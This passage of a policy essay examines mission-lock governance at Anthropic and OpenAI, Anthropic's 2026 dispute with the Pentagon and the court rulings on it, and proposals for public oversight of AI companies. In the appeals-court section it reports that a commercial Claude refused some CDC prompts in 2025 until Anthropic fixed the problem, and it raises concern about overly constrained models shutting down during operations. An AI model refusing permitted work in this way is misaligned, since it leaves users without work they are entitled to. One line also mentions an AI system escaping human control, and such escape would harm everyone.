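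In this reply, trustees are caretakers until the legislature acts. That role is easier to defend than a permanent right to decide, but it also gives critics a standard for judging the trustees. A caretaker should support reasonable laws, give legislators the information they need to write them, and yield once those laws pass. It would count against Anthropic if the company used its trustees' judgment as a reason to resist a rule that Congress had passed.

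Another reply is that ordinary companies are no more democratic. Google and Meta also release models without asking the public, and neither has trustees committed to serving humanity. Moving power from shareholders to trustees takes no power from voters. This is correct, so abolishing the locks would not by itself make AI more democratic.

The comparison with ordinary companies is only a limited defence of the power that mission-locked companies keep. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers already rule their workers' lives with little accountability, and she treats this as a reason to reform companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike ordinary companies, also claim to act on humanity's behalf, which may earn them trust from customers, employees and officials. If it does, people can reasonably ask them for more accountability in return.

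The trustees' power is also narrower than some criticism suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose most of the directors, who oversee the executives, who decide how Claude behaves, so complaints about how Claude treats its users are mostly about the executives' decisions.

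### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Legislation cannot easily protect people from a government that controls the legislature or ignores it. A company that does not answer to officials can at least refuse to help them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Defense Department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

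Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

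Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even non-military business. OpenAI took over as a supplier.

#### What each side argued

Hegseth put the democratic objection plainly when he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government on appeal, developed the objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects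 to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Fortune (2026) reported that Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, said such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people". He also pointed out that defining even a simple term can be a policy decision. A ban on targeting innocent civilians, for example, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting.

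Anthropic explained its exceptions in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic later added that private companies should not take part in "operational decision-making", and that its own exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

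The government disputed this. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If that is accurate, it comes close to the operational role that Anthropic disclaimed. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a contract term. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was in place.

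Podcast host Rob Wiblin defended the company in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He argued that democracy lets voters choose who runs the military but does not oblige anyone to sell those leaders whatever they want. He thought the Pentagon could rightfully have ended the contract and found another supplier. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to oppose them. The poll weakens Hegseth's claim to speak for the people on this issue, but a favorable poll does not give Anthropic any authority either.

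#### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She objected to the sweeping penalties, not to the department's right to choose its own suppliers, which nobody disputed. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk.

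A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. By two votes to one, the judges found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but a model can be trained to refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

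On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its lawyers argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

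#### How far a private company can check the state

Whether Anthropic had a "veto" depends on whether the Pentagon could buy from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI soon replaced Anthropic. A replaceable supplier that refuses is only declining a sale, as companies in a democracy are ordinarily free to do. If one company's models were so much better that the military could not do without them, its refusal would decide public policy, and Luckey's objection would be much stronger. Because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, the refusal was legitimate but also a weak check on the government.

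Amodei's reasons also differ in strength. Anthropic knows better than most people how often Claude makes mistakes, so its judgment about autonomous weapons deserves weight. But it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a free country should permit, so on that subject it can claim only the right anyone has to refuse to take part in what they consider wrong.

The dispute is better evidence for the value of independent companies than for mission locks. Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, represented the company in the February meeting, and no trustee appears in the court's account of the negotiations. OpenAI, which also had a mission lock and was controlled by a charity, took the work. The Trust may still have helped, because directors who answered only to investors might have given in sooner when the designation threatened billions of dollars in business. But Amodei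 and his sister also sat on the board, and both might have resisted without the Trust.

Anthropic also needed public institutions to defy the government. Without the First Amendment and a judge willing to enforce it, the company would have had to accept the penalties or give way. In the week after the ban, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, drew a similar conclusion in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026). They argued that the lesson was that democratic structures needed renovating, not that one AI company was more ethical than another.

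### Two attorneys general and everyone else

OpenAI's defenders can point out that its trustees answer to elected officials, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation. But those officials represent only about 40 million people, roughly 12 percent of Americans and half a percent of the world's population.

Legally, this need not matter, because the attorneys general act for the charity's beneficiaries, wherever they live. Californians and foreigners also share an interest in preventing the gravest risks. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten both, so an attorney general who prevented that to protect local voters would also protect everyone else.

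The interests of Californians and people elsewhere diverge on smaller harms and on money. Californians gain jobs and tax revenue from OpenAI, while people elsewhere share the risks without those benefits. When Rob Bonta promised in October 2025 to watch over OpenAI, he spoke of "the safety of all Californians", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That is his job, but a person in Kenya or Brazil who thinks he has neglected the mission cannot vote against him. In the eighteenth century, American colonists rejected British politicians' claim that Parliament represented them even though they could not vote for it.

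Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a private check has the same limit. The company refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A supplier to the American military may have good reasons to draw the line there, but a trust's mission to benefit humanity does not by itself give foreigners the protection that Americans get.

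People outside the United States depend more on their own governments, which can regulate any company that wants to sell there. This gives the European Union considerable influence, but a small, poor country very little. Even the government of a large market has limited control over what a foreign laboratory does before its product goes on sale. The two attorneys general therefore make OpenAI accountable to the law and, to some extent, to their own voters, but hardly at all to most of the people it promises to benefit.

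### Ways to give the public a part

Several changes could make mission locks more accountable, from publishing documents, which gives the public information but no votes, to giving citizens control of a company's most powerful share.

#### Published agreements

A rule could require companies to publish the documents that define their guardians' powers. Journalists, legislators and researchers would gain most, because they could check a company's claims and press for changes. At OpenAI, such a rule would have revealed the old profit caps, the formula for the Foundation's warrant, and the 2024 resolution that set out the Safety and Security Committee's authority. In 2025, critics could have judged whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit before the attorneys general accepted it.

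Publishing the agreements would not show how guardians use their powers, and companies might write vaguer ones if they had to publish them. Anthropic published its trust agreement in October 2026, but outsiders still do not know whether the trustees have ever disagreed with the company about a model. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions such as releases. Publishing those records after a delay, without technical secrets, would tell the public more about how guardians act than the founding documents can.

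#### Wider standing to sue

Legislators could let more people ask a court to make guardians do their duty. At present, being a member of the public that a mission is meant to benefit usually doesn't give someone standing. A statute might give standing to former employees, established public-interest groups, or a fixed number of citizens acting together. Anthropic could also act without a statute, by giving an independent body whose members have no ties to the company the power to enforce the Trust.

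The groups that petitioned Bonta about OpenAI in April 2025 could have brought their own case instead of asking him to act. They would have been more credible plaintiffs than Musk, who ran a competitor. Musk lost because he sued too late, and these groups might have sued in time.

The main beneficiaries would be judges, who would have to decide what benefits humanity, and organisations that can afford lawyers. Competitors could fund lawsuits to delay a rival or learn its secrets. A statute could reduce these dangers by excluding competitors, requiring a judge's permission to proceed, and letting courts order action but not award damages. It could do little about judges' reluctance to second-guess technical decisions.

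#### State consent rights

If California had a right of consent instead of 21 days' notice, OpenAI could not make certain major changes until the attorney general agreed. The company, rather than the state, would have to go to court over a disputed change. For example, an attorney general with few staff could, by doing nothing, block the Foundation's directors from giving up their special shares.

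A formal right would have made less difference during the restructuring itself. OpenAI's investors wanted a quick result and a lawsuit would have delayed it, so the attorneys general already had something close to a veto. The right would matter more in future, when OpenAI may be under less pressure.

The consent right could fail in two ways. An attorney general friendly to the company could approve a harmful change and make it look legitimate, while a hostile or ambitious one could withhold consent to win unrelated concessions such as local jobs. The federal government has increasingly sought such rights. Fortune (2026) reports a Cato Institute estimate that the government already has stakes in 20 private companies, including warrants and golden shares, although others contest the libertarian think tank's figure. An administration that tried to punish Anthropic for refusing a contract might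 use a consent right in the same way.

#### Publicly appointed directors

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public wealth fund. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his office, says the government would get voting shares and "an equal representation on each company's board" so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens.

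At OpenAI, public directors could have demanded to know about the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but they would have faced the same difficulty as the committee if staff never told the board. The fund's shares would also dilute every other owner, including the Foundation. At Anthropic, if equal representation meant as many public directors as private ones, the Trust's four directors would go from a majority on a board of seven to a minority on a board of 14.

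The power would go to whichever administration was in office. If the bill had been law in February 2026, the officials who wanted Claude without restrictions could have appointed half of Anthropic's board, and the company could hardly have refused them. Congress could reduce the danger by giving directors long, staggered terms or by letting several institutions choose them, but reducing the president's influence over the board would also reduce the influence of the voters who elect the president.

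A government that owns half of an AI company gains from the company's growth, which could make it slower to regulate. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry that a few technology companies are gathering too much power, but they reach "a vastly different conclusion" about the remedy.

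#### A golden share controlled by citizens

Seger and colleagues propose a citizens' trust holding a share that could outvote all the others. As an alternative, they suggest an oversight board of citizens drawn by lot. They describe a second version as "perhaps a more palatable option", in which citizens drawn by lot would choose the board from a list of nominees. State governors or other officials could make the nominations. Two or three of the board's members might have to vote as a public poll or a citizens' assembly directed.

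Choosing by lot has an advantage over both elections and appointments, because neither the company nor the government can pick sympathetic people. It has also been tried on a large scale. Organisers held a pilot global assembly on climate change online in 2021, and Meta gathered about 6,000 randomly selected users to discuss rules on bullying (Fortune, 2023). However, neither trial gave its participants control of a company, which is much harder than discussing a policy.

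If OpenAI had had such a share, citizens could have had the final say on ending the profit cap, and the company would have had to explain the exchange to people with no stake in it. In November 2023, citizens could have rejected the new directors Altman and Microsoft's executives had discussed. They could not have stopped employees from leaving, so they would have faced much the same choice as the old board. But employees might have found it harder to dismiss a decision by a cross-section of the public than one by four directors.

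If a trust's members were citizens drawn by lot, the people who briefed them would gain a great deal of power. The members would mostly be new to AI and would depend on the company for evidence about its models. Short terms would protect them from lobbying but make them less experienced than the managers they oversaw. They would need their own staff and advisers, and someone would have to choose those people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls Anthropic's Trust a promising early step towards accountable companies but says its ability to withstand shareholder pressure is unproven. A citizens' trust would face the same pressure, and its members would have less expertise.

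Private trusteeship would also be only as secure as the document that created it. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal that does not rely on a company's charter. A randomly selected council would approve a small set of constitutions, the documents that guide how AI models behave, and only companies that adopted one could win federal contracts. But officials would have to apply that condition fairly, and a company willing to give up government business could ignore it.

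Congress could instead require a citizens' trust, so that a company could not abolish it. Congress would then have to decide which public to draw from. A sample of Americans would leave out most of the people an AI company can harm. A worldwide sample would give some of them a vote for the first time, but Congress might be unwilling to let foreigners overrule an American company or decide what it may sell to the American military.
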